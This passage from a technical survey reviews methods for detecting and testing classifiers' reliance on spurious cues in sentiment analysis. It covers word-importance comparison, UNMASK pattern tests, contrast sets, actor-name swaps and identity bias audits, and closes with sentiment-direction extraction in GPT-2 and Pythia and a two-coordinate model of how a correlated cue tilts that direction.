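*Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier workshop paper, tested the idea on the words that Wang and Culotta's annotators had labelled. For each dataset, it flagged as many words as the annotators had marked as spurious, then measured the share of flagged words that the annotators had also marked. With a trained word classifier, this share was 31.5% using effects and 46.1% using PN and PS on movie reviews, and 37.0% and 41.2% on Kindle reviews. The annotators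 had marked 34% of the labelled movie words and 54% of the labelled Kindle words as spurious, so picking labelled words at random would have done better than either method on Kindle.

The later paper reports better word identification, with an AUC above 0.8 on SST-2 for one model, using word labels that a language model generated and people checked. It also adds a training term meant to make representations depend more on the words identified as causal. The gains in sentiment accuracy were modest. A BERT classifier trained on food reviews scored 76.9% on IMDB with ordinary training, 76.9% with words chosen by matching, and 78.3% with the new method. On SST-2, it scored 74.8%, 76.4% and 77.8%, respectively.

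### Comparing a classifier's behaviour across datasets

A word can predict the label without affecting a trained classifier, so another approach starts from the classifier. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) first scores each word's importance based on how much BERT attends to it. The highest-scoring words include both genuine and spurious cues.

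They then run the same classifier on a second dataset for the same task and subtract each word's importance there from its importance in the first. The difference is small for "great", which matters in reviews of both films and restaurants, but larger for "Spielberg", which matters only in film reviews and so moves up the list. Unfortunately, real sentiment words that are specific to one domain also move up, such as "ambitious" for films and "delicious" for restaurants.

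Wang and colleagues filter out such words by replacing each candidate with synonyms and measuring the change in accuracy. They drop words for which the change is small, because a classifier that has learned what "delicious" means should do about as well with "tasty". In one kitchen-product review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive, although the review was a complaint about mould in both versions.

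Three crowd workers judged whether each of the top 50 words determined the sentiment of sample sentences. The share they considered spurious rose over the three steps:

| Dataset | Importance only | After comparing datasets | After replacing synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

By the workers' standard, two-thirds of the final SST-2 list were still genuine sentiment words. Some of the words they accepted as spurious are also debatable, such as "recycled", which is usually a criticism when it describes a plot. A test on occupations had a clearer standard for scoring, a list of 12 gendered words such as "she" and "mr" in biographies of surgeons and physicians. Nine of them were in the method's top 50.

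The comparison requires a second dataset in which the cue is absent or at least unimportant. Such a dataset is easy to find when the cue is the name of a director or a saucepan brand. But if customers on both sites write "8/10" or put their complaints in capitals, the cue matters in both datasets and the subtraction cancels it. Ravuru and Srivastava object that a clean reference dataset rarely exists when the bias comes from annotation procedures that several datasets share.

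Removing spurious words may improve a classifier only slightly. Wang and colleagues masked the words that annotators had confirmed as spurious and retrained the classifier. Accuracy rose from 71.5% to 72.8% when it was trained on kitchen reviews and tested on SST-2, and from 87.4% to 87.7% when it was trained on SST-2 and tested on kitchen reviews. On kitchen reviews that contained the identified words, the original classifier was already right 99.15% of the time, and retraining did not change this.

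The importance scores can also be unreliable. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted shortcuts in text-classification data so that they knew which words mattered, then checked whether standard scoring methods ranked those words highly. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple shortcuts. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) recommends training a model that is certain to use a known cue and checking that the chosen method finds it before trusting the method on a real model.

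### UNMASK: patterns that a program can check

The methods so far mostly search for single words. In UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava instead have a language model propose patterns, which can involve length, punctuation or combinations of words. They give GPT-4o small batches of training texts without the labels and ask for surface patterns that the task does not require. Each proposal must include a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text. One IMDB pattern, for instance, checks whether a review contains "laughable", "stupid" or "crap". A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description, and GPT-4o rewrites it if not. The pipeline also merges near-duplicates, which reduced 625 proposals to 172 on MNLI.

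The program next tests every pattern on 5,000 texts, using 70% for discovery and 30% for replication. On the discovery texts it applies Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of an association at least as strong as the observed one if the pattern and the label were unrelated. Because hundreds of tests would produce some false positives by chance, the program applies a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries. A pattern also needs an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and has to pass again on the replication texts. The program then drops patterns that occur in almost every text with a given label or predict the label poorly. It ranks the rest by an equal mix of log odds ratio, precision (how often a text with the pattern has the label) and coverage (how many texts with the label have the pattern), and keeps the top ten.

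Only then does the trained classifier enter. Ravuru and Srivastava first look at texts in which the pattern is present but the label is not the one it usually goes with. If the classifier predicts the usual label more often there than in texts without the pattern, they proceed to counterfactual edits. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The Python test confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without being told the intended answer. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. The measure of reliance is the change in the classifier's probability for the associated label:

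Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

They count a pattern as exploited if the average falls by more than 3 percentage points and the fall is statistically significant at the 1% level.

On MNLI, BERT exploited nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six. In toxicity detection, the search also found cues that word counts missed. The ten words with the highest PMI on CivilComments were all insults, while UNMASK's ten patterns, found without access to the identity labels, included terms for six of the eight annotated identities.

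A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits from these two tasks and found that 94 kept the right label. But a verdict of "not exploited" can also result from too few edits. The MNLI pattern for which neither model met the criterion, "always" or "every" followed by "never" or "no", had only 27 usable pairs. Removing it lowered the predicted probability by 7.4 points on average, well over the threshold, but the change was not statistically significant. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that their test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed in one BERT run.

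### The null result on sentiment

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on BERT classifiers trained on SST-2 and IMDB. The filter returned ten patterns for each dataset, with strong associations by the usual standards. None of the patterns that they could test counted as exploited:

| | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns selected | 10 | 10 |
| Mean odds ratio | 4.94 | 5.14 |
| Patterns with enough texts to test | 5 | 8 |
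| Patterns exploited | 0 | 0 |
| Mean Δp, in percentage points | −0.26 | −0.67 |

No individual change was significant even at the 5% level. As a check, Ravuru and Srivastava debiased the IMDB classifier on the eight patterns by retraining its last layer on balanced groups. This left its accuracy almost unchanged, at 91.85% compared with 92.07% for ordinary training.

All twenty patterns consist of sentiment vocabulary, such as "superb", "worst" and "not enough", and none involves directors, actors or genres. The experiment therefore tested whether the classifiers misuse words that they ought to use, so we cannot conclude from it that sentiment classifiers ignore spurious cues.

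The result also doesn't show that the classifiers ignore these words. The edits have to preserve the sentiment, so GPT-4o must replace "superb" in a rave review with something equally enthusiastic, and a classifier that interprets the new wording correctly will give the same prediction. Ravuru and Srivastava offer two readings of the result. One is that sentiment words correlate with the label because they express what the task measures, which fits the evidence. The other is that the models have learned to ignore these correlations. This doesn't follow, because a classifier could depend heavily on "superb" and still pass the test by depending just as heavily on the replacement.

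IMDB reviews also average 231 tokens, so most contain other evidence of the reviewer's opinion. As in Cheng and colleagues' Kindle data, changing one of many sentiment words may have little effect even if each one matters.

The sentiment experiment was also small, with one architecture and one random seed, whereas the MNLI experiments used two architectures and three seeds. Half of the SST-2 patterns went untested because too few sentences contained them. The human check of the edits included no sentiment texts. The measured changes were so close to zero that more runs might well give the same result for these patterns, but they would not show whether it holds for other kinds of cue.

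The search is unlikely to find a cue like Spielberg. Coverage counts for a third of the ranking, which favours words that occur in many reviews. Names are also unlikely to pass the significance test. If a director's name occurs in 10 of the 1,500 held-out reviews and nine of them are positive, Fisher's test gives a probability of about 0.02. That would ordinarily be significant, but the cutoff after correction was about 0.004 on MNLI. A larger sample would help with names, but not with topic or style. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that a fixed test on the text can't capture these. A review can be recognisably about horror films without containing any particular word.

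### A cue that the search missed

Some IMDB reviewers include a score such as "8/10" in the text. A line of Python could detect these scores, but they were not among UNMASK's ten patterns. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) found this cue by using a language model to search for small edits that reversed a classifier's prediction, rather than by removing a suspected cue and keeping the sentiment. The edits showed that the IMDB classifier relied on numerical ratings.

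In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) measured how ratings in the text of 100 reviews affected a BERT classifier's predictions. Deleting the rating reversed 9% of predictions. Subtracting it from ten, so that 9 became 1, reversed 34%. Giving every positive review a 1 and every negative review a 10 reversed 38%. These results show that the classifier used the ratings, although its predictions usually stayed the same without them.

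The ratings may not be spurious, since a reader learns something about the reviewer's opinion from "2/10" but not from "Spielberg". Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the ratings an artifact because the task is supposed to be inferring sentiment from prose.

The same experiment compared ways of finding the cue. One of the five words with the highest PMI in the training data was a number from 1 to 10. Integrated gradients, which scores each word's contribution to a prediction, ranked such a number among the top five words for 78% of the test reviews. The best method, which also looked for words shared by the training reviews most similar to the test review, reached 99%. These percentages are not directly comparable with the PMI result, because every test review contained a rating. Pezeshkpour and colleagues say that assembling such a test set is the hardest part of the procedure, since it must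 contain examples of a problem the developer may not yet know about.

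## Testing whether a classifier relies on a cue

To find out whether a classifier uses a cue on the shortlist, a researcher has to separate the cue from the sentiment. If a hostile review names Spielberg, the researcher can rewrite only the opinion or replace only the name. Another option is to choose a test set of unedited reviews in which the name no longer goes with praise.

| Test | What changes | Result if the classifier ignores the cue | What a failure shows |
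|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment-reversing edit | The opinion | The prediction reverses | The classifier missed the change or relied on something the editor left in place |
| Cue swap | The cue | The prediction stays the same | The classifier responds to this cue |
| Shifted test set | The selection of texts | Accuracy stays about the same | These texts are harder for the classifier, possibly because of the cue |

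### Reversing the sentiment

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of IMDB reviews. They excluded the longest fifth of the reviews and sampled 2,500 of the rest. Workers had to make the opposite label apply, keep the review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. In one review, "fantastic" became "supposed to be fantastic". This produced 2,440 usable pairs of original and revised reviews, of which 488 were for testing.

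Editors have little reason to change a film's genre or its director's name, so these cues occur equally often with each label in the pairs. A classifier that used only the unedited words would make the same prediction for both versions and be right about exactly one of them. If it was right on 60% of the originals, it would be right on 40% of the revisions.

Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,707 reviews of one kind and tested them on both:

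| Classifier | Trained on originals: accuracy on originals | Accuracy on revisions | Trained on revisions: accuracy on originals | Accuracy on revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, using word frequencies | 80.0% | 51.0% | 58.3% | 91.2% |
| Bi-LSTM, a small recurrent network | 79.3% | 55.7% | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| BERT | 87.4% | 82.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |

BERT did much better than the older designs, probably because of its pretraining. Training the linear classifier on more reviews did not solve the problem. After training on 19,000 originals, it classified 87.8% of originals correctly but only 60.9% of revisions, compared with 93.2% and 88.3% for BERT.

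The linear classifiers gave large weights to irrelevant words, such as "horror" for negative and "romantic" for positive, but spurious cues don't explain the whole drop. A classifier that adds up word weights will also misclassify "supposed to be fantastic", because adding weights doesn't capture how "supposed to be" undercuts the praise. To see how much the unedited words could predict, Kaushik and colleagues cut the edited passages out of the original training reviews. Trained on what remained, the linear classifier scored 57.8% on complete reviews and the Bi-LSTM 60.2%, while BERT was at chance. The remaining words therefore contained some information about the label, but far too little to explain an accuracy of 80%.

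The edits also leave traces that let BERT learn to tell original reviews from revised ones with 77.3% accuracy, so some of the drop may come from an unfamiliar style. A review can have more than one minimal edit. When two workers revised the same review, they both changed only about a quarter of the positions that either of them changed.

When editors rewrite a review to reverse its opinion, some cues change too. One editor changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10" to keep the review coherent. A classifier that looked only at the number would get both versions right, so this test can't detect reliance on ratings. It can detect reliance on cues that editors leave alone, such as genre, but a wrong prediction doesn't show which of those cues caused it.

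A contrast set is a group of slightly altered versions of one test example, usually with a different label. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend that the researchers who build a dataset write these versions themselves, without looking at any model's predictions. A classifier is consistent on a contrast set if it labels the original and every altered version correctly. On IMDB, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original test to 84.2% on 488 edited reviews, and it was consistent on 77.8% of the pairs. Team members who had not written the edits scored 94.3% on a sample of the original reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, so the edited reviews were not much harder for people. Gardner and colleagues caution that contrast sets can only reveal failures, because nobody can write every possible variation of a review.

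Current language models do well on the pairs without training on them. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) prompted four models, including DeepSeek Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, to classify Kaushik and colleagues' reviews. Balanced accuracy, which weights the two labels equally, was between 91.7% and 94.8%. The models did worst on reviews that workers had edited from negative to positive, with accuracies of 78–90%, compared with 94–98% for the other groups.

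Faulty edits may explain part of this. All four models gave the wrong label to the same 170 texts, whereas fewer than one such text would be expected if their errors were unrelated. Nearly half of the 170 were negative reviews that workers had edited to be positive. The models' explanations pointed to leftover criticism or sarcasm, so some of these reviews may not be very positive.

Consistency adds little information about classifiers this accurate. DeepSeek was right on 95.5% of the originals and 92.0% of the revisions. It would get both versions right in 87.9% of pairs if its errors on the two versions were independent, and in 87.5% if it never got both wrong. The observed figure was 87.7%, between these two nearly equal values.

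### Swapping an actor's name

A cue swap tests a specific cue, and the result is easiest to interpret if the researcher also controls how often the cue occurred in training. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) built a dataset for this purpose, ActorCorr, in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They used a name-recognition program to find actors in IMDB reviews, estimated each actor's gender from the first name, and replaced the name with a placeholder, using matching placeholders for later mentions by first or last name alone. They then shortened each review to two sentences, around an actor's name where possible.

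The training set has 24,862 of these extracts, half of them positive. Eshuijs and colleagues altered a small share of them, inserting a "Good" actor into positive reviews and a "Bad" actor into negative ones. They used four pairs, each in a separate set of models: Morgan Freeman and Adam Sandler, Meryl Streep and Kristen Stewart, Tom Hanks and Nicolas Cage, and Cate Blanchett and Megan Fox. They chose the actors arbitrarily and matched the inserted names to the gender of the originals. Each of about 10,000 test reviews appears in three versions, one with the original actor, one with the Good actor and one with the Bad actor.

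The classifier was GPT-2, an early language model that predicts the next token. The prompt contained the review and two options, A for negative and B for positive. Eshuijs and colleagues fine-tuned the model on this format and compared only its scores for the tokens "A" and "B". When 0.3% of the training reviews contained the cue, the average accuracies over the four pairs were:

| Test reviews | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
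|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.78% | 84.09% | 54.30% |
| Negative | 33.43% | 69.91% | 87.41% |

(Eshuijs and colleagues once give this share as 0.03%, but they also put it at 72 reviews, which is about 0.3% of 24,862.)

They summarise the damage with the anti-correlated accuracy change (ACAC), the average drop in accuracy when a misleading name replaces the original:

ACAC = ½ Σ_c [Acc(original name, class c) − Acc(misleading name, class c)]

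The misleading name is the Bad actor in positive reviews and the Good actor in negative ones, so

ACAC = ½[(84.09 − 54.30) + (69.91 − 33.43)] ≈ 33 points

The robustness gap, which compares helpful names with the originals, is only about 15 points in the same data. It is smaller because a helpful name can only correct reviews that the classifier would otherwise get wrong, and there were fewer of those. The two measures are therefore not interchangeable, even for the same classifier.

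The effect depends strongly on how often the cue occurs in training. The next table shows accuracy on negative reviews, first with the original actor and then with the Good one:

| Share of training reviews with the cue | Freeman | Streep | Hanks | Blanchett |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 69.6% → 53.7% | 77.6% → 76.8% | 79.4% → 79.3% | 86.7% → 71.8% |
| 0.3% | 80.0% → 55.9% | 67.0% → 15.7% | 72.5% → 31.6% | 60.2% → 30.6% |
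| 1% | 83.1% → 1.3% | 75.1% → 7.3% | 71.8% → 1.5% | 77.3% → 4.2% |

With a name in 0.1% of the training reviews (about 25), two names lowered accuracy by about 15 points, while the other two had almost no effect. At 1%, the model predicted the label associated with the name nearly every time. At 0.1%, a misleading name still lowered accuracy by 4 points when only 80% of the training reviews with that name had the matching label.

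Some of the effect may come from pretraining, when GPT-2 could have learned to associate Blanchett with praise. Her name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 5.5 points even when only two or three of the fine-tuning reviews (0.01%) had the cue. This drop could instead be chance, since there was only one model for each pair and frequency.

A name also has unusual influence in a two-sentence extract, because the extract may omit the clearest statement of the reviewer's opinion. Accuracy with the original actors was only 77%. A full review would contain more evidence besides the name, so these percentages do not estimate how often an actor's name misleads a classifier in ordinary use. They show that a cue can be rare in the training data and still dominate predictions when it appears. In GPT-2, a few attention heads in the last layers account for much of the effect.

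Grunenwald and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with a different classifier, using the names Freeman and Sandler as cues. They trained a linear head on the frozen representations of DistilBERT, a small version of BERT. The names appeared in 5% of the training reviews and matched the label every time in one half of the data and 85% of the time in the other. Accuracy was 75.9% with the original names, 87.0% with helpful ones and 57.4% with misleading ones, for an ACAC of 18.6 points. This effect is substantial but much smaller than GPT-2's when the cue appeared in 1% of reviews, so a cue's frequency alone does not determine how much a classifier relies on it.

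### Averages that conceal the effect

The same experiment shows that overall accuracy can hide a classifier's reliance on a cue. The DistilBERT classifier was 73.9% accurate across all three versions of the test reviews, slightly below its 75.5% on data like its training set, because its gains from helpful names offset most of its losses from misleading ones.

Pooled accuracy can be higher for the classifier that relies more on the cue. Grunenwald and colleagues also trained a version with a strong penalty meant to discourage it from using the names. Its pooled accuracy was lower, at 70.4%, but it correctly classified 67.1% of the reviews with misleading names, almost ten points more than the ordinary classifier.

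ACAC has a related problem because it keeps the sign of each difference, so changes in opposite directions partly cancel. In the penalised classifier, Freeman's name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points, and Sandler's name raised accuracy on positive reviews by 5.1 points. The resulting ACAC was only 4.9 points, but the average size of the two changes is about 10 points. Grunenwald and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each class separately.

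Effects can also cancel out within a class. If a swap turns ten correct predictions into errors and corrects ten others, accuracy stays the same even though the swap changed twenty predictions. Counting the changed predictions would reveal this. The count still needs to be compared with that from a neutral swap, since replacing any name with another may change a few predictions.

### Removing or reversing the link

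A shifted test set can reveal reliance without a matched version of each review. The result depends on whether the researcher removes the link between cue and label or reverses it. Suppose that a classifier simply follows the cue in 40% of reviews and reads the other 60%, getting 90% of those right:

- If the cue always agrees with the label, accuracy is 40 + 54 = 94%.
- If the cue is unrelated to the label, it is right half the time, and accuracy is 20 + 54 = 74%.
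- If the cue always points to the wrong label, accuracy is 0 + 54 = 54%.

The same classifier drops 20 points in one test and 40 in the other, so a drop on a reversed test set can't be compared directly with a drop on a set where the link is absent.

Reversing a cue is useful because it can push accuracy below chance, which difficult texts alone would rarely do. Grunenwald and colleagues demonstrated this on a task other than sentiment classification, predicting whether readers found a book review helpful. They inserted the word "moon" or "sun" throughout each review to signal the label, and corrupted a fifth of the training labels to make the real evidence less reliable. A classifier trained in the ordinary way scored 81.4% when the inserted word usually matched the label and 11.7% when it never did.

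They also reversed a link without editing any text, by selecting which reviews to include. The classifier predicted whether a book review was helpful, and the spurious cue was the review's sentiment, judged by its star rating. Most of the helpful training reviews were favourable and most of the unhelpful ones were hostile. Accuracy fell from 84.3% to 54.4% on a test set of helpful but hostile reviews and unhelpful but favourable ones. The texts are natural, but the comparison is less controlled than a swap, because a helpful hostile review may differ from a helpful favourable one in length or in how it argues, and either difference could make it harder to classify.

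### Swapping names and identities in sentiment systems

Researchers have also used cue swaps to test whether sentiment systems respond to people's names and identities. For *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) wrote 11 sentence templates, such as "[person] feels [emotion]". They filled the templates with emotion words and with first names common among African Americans or European Americans, or with pairs such as "my daughter" and "my son". The resulting 8,640 sentences make up the Equity Evaluation Corpus.

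They added the sentences to the test data of a 2018 competition in which systems scored the sentiment or the strength of an emotion in tweets from 0 to 1. The 50 teams did not learn the purpose of the sentences until the competition was over. More than three-quarters of the 219 submissions consistently gave higher scores to sentences about one gender or race. On anger, for instance, 21 of 46 submissions scored sentences about women higher, 13 scored sentences about men higher, and 12 showed no significant difference. The average differences were below 0.03, but some systems scored the two sentences in a pair up to 0.34 apart.

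These systems are old and the sentences are simple. *BTC-SAM* (Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write more varied test sentences for sentiment classifiers. The user specifies a type of bias and the groups to compare. The language model then lists stereotypes about each group, writes sentences about them, swaps the group and rewords the results. If a classifier gives the two versions different labels, it is counted as biased. The paper found that rewording exposed biases that the initial sentences had missed.

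Group terms are harder to swap cleanly in more natural sentences. Kardkovács and colleagues cite an older, crowd-written sentence that mocks Asian people's eyes. Replacing "Asians" with "White people" makes it nonsensical, so a different prediction would not be good evidence of bias. Their own method has some trouble keeping the group fixed. In one published example, a rewording that should have kept the identity changed "the Asian engineer" to "the Eastern technician". The first drafts were also 78–93% positive, so the rewording step asks for antonyms and negations.

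In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) tested 16 language models with publicly available weights, including versions of Llama and Qwen. They inserted the names of 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries into machine-written sentences. One task was to classify the sentiment towards the named person, company or country, and the others included judging leadership and financial risk. Each task had about 1,000 templates, in English, Russian and Chinese. The wording of each template was meant to determine the answer, whichever name was inserted.

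For each name and template, they calculated the average value of the labels under the model's probabilities, with favourable labels counting as higher. They then standardised it against the other names in the same template:

δ = (s − μ) / σ

Here s is the value for one name, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all names. The final score is the average of δ over templates. Across all tasks and models, Jacinda Ardern scored +0.55 and Donald Trump −0.87 among politicians, and Sweden scored +0.62 and North Korea −1.26 among countries. Left-wing and centrist politicians averaged 0.040, compared with −0.052 for right-wing and far-right politicians.

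To check that the artificial sentences could stand in for real ones, Elbouanani and colleagues also swapped politicians' names in 500 sentences of journalism. For two versions of Llama, the sentiment scores from real and artificial sentences correlated at 0.89 to 0.98. This supports the ranking of the names, but not any particular error rate. Dividing by σ gives every template the same spread, whether changing the name moves the probability of "positive" by half a percentage point or by fifty, so a reader cannot tell from a score of −0.87 how often Trump's name would change a label. Larger models have larger bias scores (0.105 on average, compared with 0.076), but for the same reason, this could mean that names affect them more consistently rather than more strongly.

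Wang and Song's main experiment measures errors directly, though for hate speech rather than sentiment. They used 421 templates, each filled in with seven groups, and defined a group's excess error as its error rate minus the average for the other six groups in the same templates. All four models had balanced accuracies above 95%, but one, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. It classified "I have so much disdain for these women" as personal dislike but the same sentence about trans people as hateful.

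Using identical templates also prevented a misleading comparison. In the full test set, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% for any other group. When Wang and Song compared only templates that existed for all seven groups, the excess fell to 3.6 points. Most of the original errors involved slurs that members of the group had reclaimed, and the test set included such sentences for only some groups.

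## Finding the sentiment direction, and how correlated data tilt it

Swapping a name shows whether a prediction depends on it, but not how the network encodes the name relative to sentiment. Measuring that requires a sentiment direction, which researchers usually find by comparing positive and negative texts. If a cue correlates with the label in those texts, the resulting direction partly reflects the cue.

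### Five ways to extract a direction

All the standard methods begin by running positive and negative texts through the network and recording each text's representation h at a chosen layer and token. This produces two clouds of points. The methods differ in how they choose a direction between them:

- Mean difference: average the positive representations, average the negative ones and subtract, v = μ₊ − μ₋.
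- Logistic regression: train a linear probe that converts w·h + b into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), and adjust w to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The direction is w/‖w‖.
- Principal component analysis (PCA): ignore the labels and find the direction along which all the points together vary most. This is the sentiment direction only if sentiment is the largest source of variation.
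- K-means with two clusters: place two centres, assign each point to the nearer one, move each centre to the average of its points, and repeat until nothing changes. The direction runs from one centre to the other. This method also ignores the labels.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS): take two texts with opposite sentiment and replace the part of one representation that lies along a trial direction θ with the other's, h₁ − (θ·h₁)θ + (θ·h₂)θ. Run the rest of the network on the result, and adjust θ until the swap moves the prediction as far as possible towards the other label.

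The first four depend only on how the representations are arranged. DAS also depends on what the later layers respond to.

### Tests on GPT-2 and Pythia

In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared all five methods, mainly on GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of early language models with at most 2.8 billion parameters. They fitted the directions to the models' representations of the adjective in artificial reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it". Only the adjective and the verb varied between reviews, so differences in actor or genre could not affect the directions.

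In the first layer of the largest Pythia model, the mean difference and logistic regression gave nearly identical directions, with a cosine of 0.999. The mean-difference direction had a cosine of 0.96 with the direction from K-means, 0.86 with that from DAS and 0.80 with that from PCA. A random direction had a cosine of at most 0.02 with any of them. Tigges and colleagues concluded that the methods all find noisy versions of one direction. But a cosine of 0.86 is an angle of about 31°, and the directions differed considerably in their effects.

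To measure those effects, they took pairs of texts with opposite sentiment and swapped only the component along the direction. The 2023 preprint of this work, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, gives the share of predictions that the swap reversed in a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, using the best layer for each method:

| Method | Artificial reviews | Real movie-review phrases (SST) |
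|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Mean difference | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0.0% | 0.6% |

All five directions affect the output, even on real phrases that look nothing like the artificial reviews. DAS has the largest effect, partly because it optimises for that effect. If the rest of the network were a single linear head w, the best θ would maximise (θ·v)(θ·w), where v is the mean difference. That θ lies halfway between v and w, so DAS combines the direction in which the texts differ with the direction that most affects the output. Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS may overfit or produce representations that ordinary texts never would. Versions that swapped two or three dimensions reversed fewer predictions on the real phrases, 49.0% and 39.4% respectively.

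They also erased the DAS direction from the largest Pythia model by replacing the component along it with its average at every layer and token. On SST sentences the model had classified correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to 62% (guessing would give 50%). On 2,000 IMDB reviews, it fell from 100% to 57%. Erasing random directions changed accuracy on SST by less than one point.

### Sentiment at commas and full stops

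Commas have no sentiment of their own, but erasing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy on SST from 100% to 82%, almost half of the total drop. Replacing each comma's whole representation with an average lowered accuracy by about the same amount, 19 points. The sentiment direction therefore accounted for nearly everything the commas contributed to this task.

A second experiment used short stories in which, for example, Jack loves parties and another character hates them, and the model has to predict how Jack feels about an invitation. Tigges and colleagues replaced the information that later tokens receive from parts of the story with information from the opposite story. They then measured the gap between the model's scores for the two possible answers. Replacing the information from the phrases about parties reduced this gap by 38%, replacing it from the commas and full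 stops reduced it by 37%, and replacing all of it reduced the gap by 75%. The punctuation mattered more when irrelevant sentences followed each phrase. The full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases with no extra text, and 1.15 times the effect with 22 extra tokens.

The model apparently stores a clause's sentiment at the punctuation mark and uses it later. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) also found that blanking out only the full stops at layer 4 made GPT-2 perform badly. The direction a researcher finds therefore depends on where they read the representation. In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, the best results often came from combining the average, maximum and minimum over all the tokens rather than from the last token alone.

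### Newer models

Later work has repeated the erasure test on more capable models. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, estimated a direction without any positive or negative labels. He wrote about 50 short passages for each of nine emotional categories, such as joy, fear and neutral, averaged the representations within each category, and took the first principal component of the nine averages. He then projected this direction out at every layer and token while the models classified SST-2 sentences:

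| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average change for three random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 88.0% | 82.5% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.4% | 68.6% | −0.9 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 50.5% | −0.1 points |

Removing the direction lowers accuracy in all three models, but only Qwen3-8B's falls to chance. Llama still classifies most sentences correctly. Either Llama represents sentiment along several directions or the emotion passages gave a poor estimate of the main one, and this experiment doesn't show which.

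Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, added the ordinary mean difference to each token's representation at one layer of two small Qwen2.5 models, scaled to 5% of the representation's length. On SST-2, this moved the log-odds of "positive" over "negative" by 1.19 in the smaller model and 2.33 in the larger. The strongest of 50 random directions moved them by 0.22 and 0.47. Radwan had found that adding his direction did not steer Qwen or Gemma models when they generated text. Since the mean difference does shift Qwen's answers, his result probably came from his choice of direction or the way he measured steering, rather than from the lack of a usable sentiment direction in Qwen.

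### A two-coordinate model of the tilt

Artificial reviews leave no room for a cue, but real ones do. A model with two coordinates shows what happens then. Let y be the sentiment of a review, +1 or −1, and let a be the cue, +1 if the review names Spielberg and −1 if it doesn't. The representation is

h = (y + noise, a + noise)

where both noise terms are independent and Gaussian, with variance 1. The true sentiment direction is (1, 0) and the true cue direction is (0, 1), so the network encodes them at a right angle. Now suppose that a = y in 90% of the training reviews and that both labels are equally common. The correlation between them is ρ = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

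The two coordinates average 1 and 0.8 among positive reviews, and −1 and −0.8 among negative ones. The mean difference is therefore (2, 1.6), which points along (1, 0.8). This is arctan(0.8) = 38.7° away from the pure sentiment direction.

Logistic regression also takes into account how much the points scatter within each class. Its behaviour is easiest to see through the linear discriminant, which is

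w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where Σ is the covariance within the classes. If the classes are Gaussian clouds of the same shape, logistic regression arrives at this direction given enough data, and here the two should be close. Within a class, the first coordinate has variance 1. The second has the noise variance of 1 plus the variance of the cue itself, 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, for a total of 1.36. The two coordinates are uncorrelated within a class, so the discriminant just divides each entry of the mean difference by its variance. It points along (1, 0.8/1.36) = (1, 0.59), which is 30.5° from pure sentiment.

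If the cue is equally common with both labels, ρ is 0 and both methods return (1, 0).

Both tilted directions do better on data like the training set than the true one does:

| Direction | Angle from sentiment | Accuracy where cue and label agree | Accuracy where they disagree | Accuracy on data like the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True sentiment | 0° | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Linear discriminant | 30.5° | 91% | 64% | 89% |
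| Mean difference | 38.7° | 92% | 56% | 88% |

Choosing the direction with the highest held-out accuracy would therefore select a tilted one. Checking that methods agree would not prevent this either, because the discriminant and the mean difference are only 8° apart (cosine 0.99).

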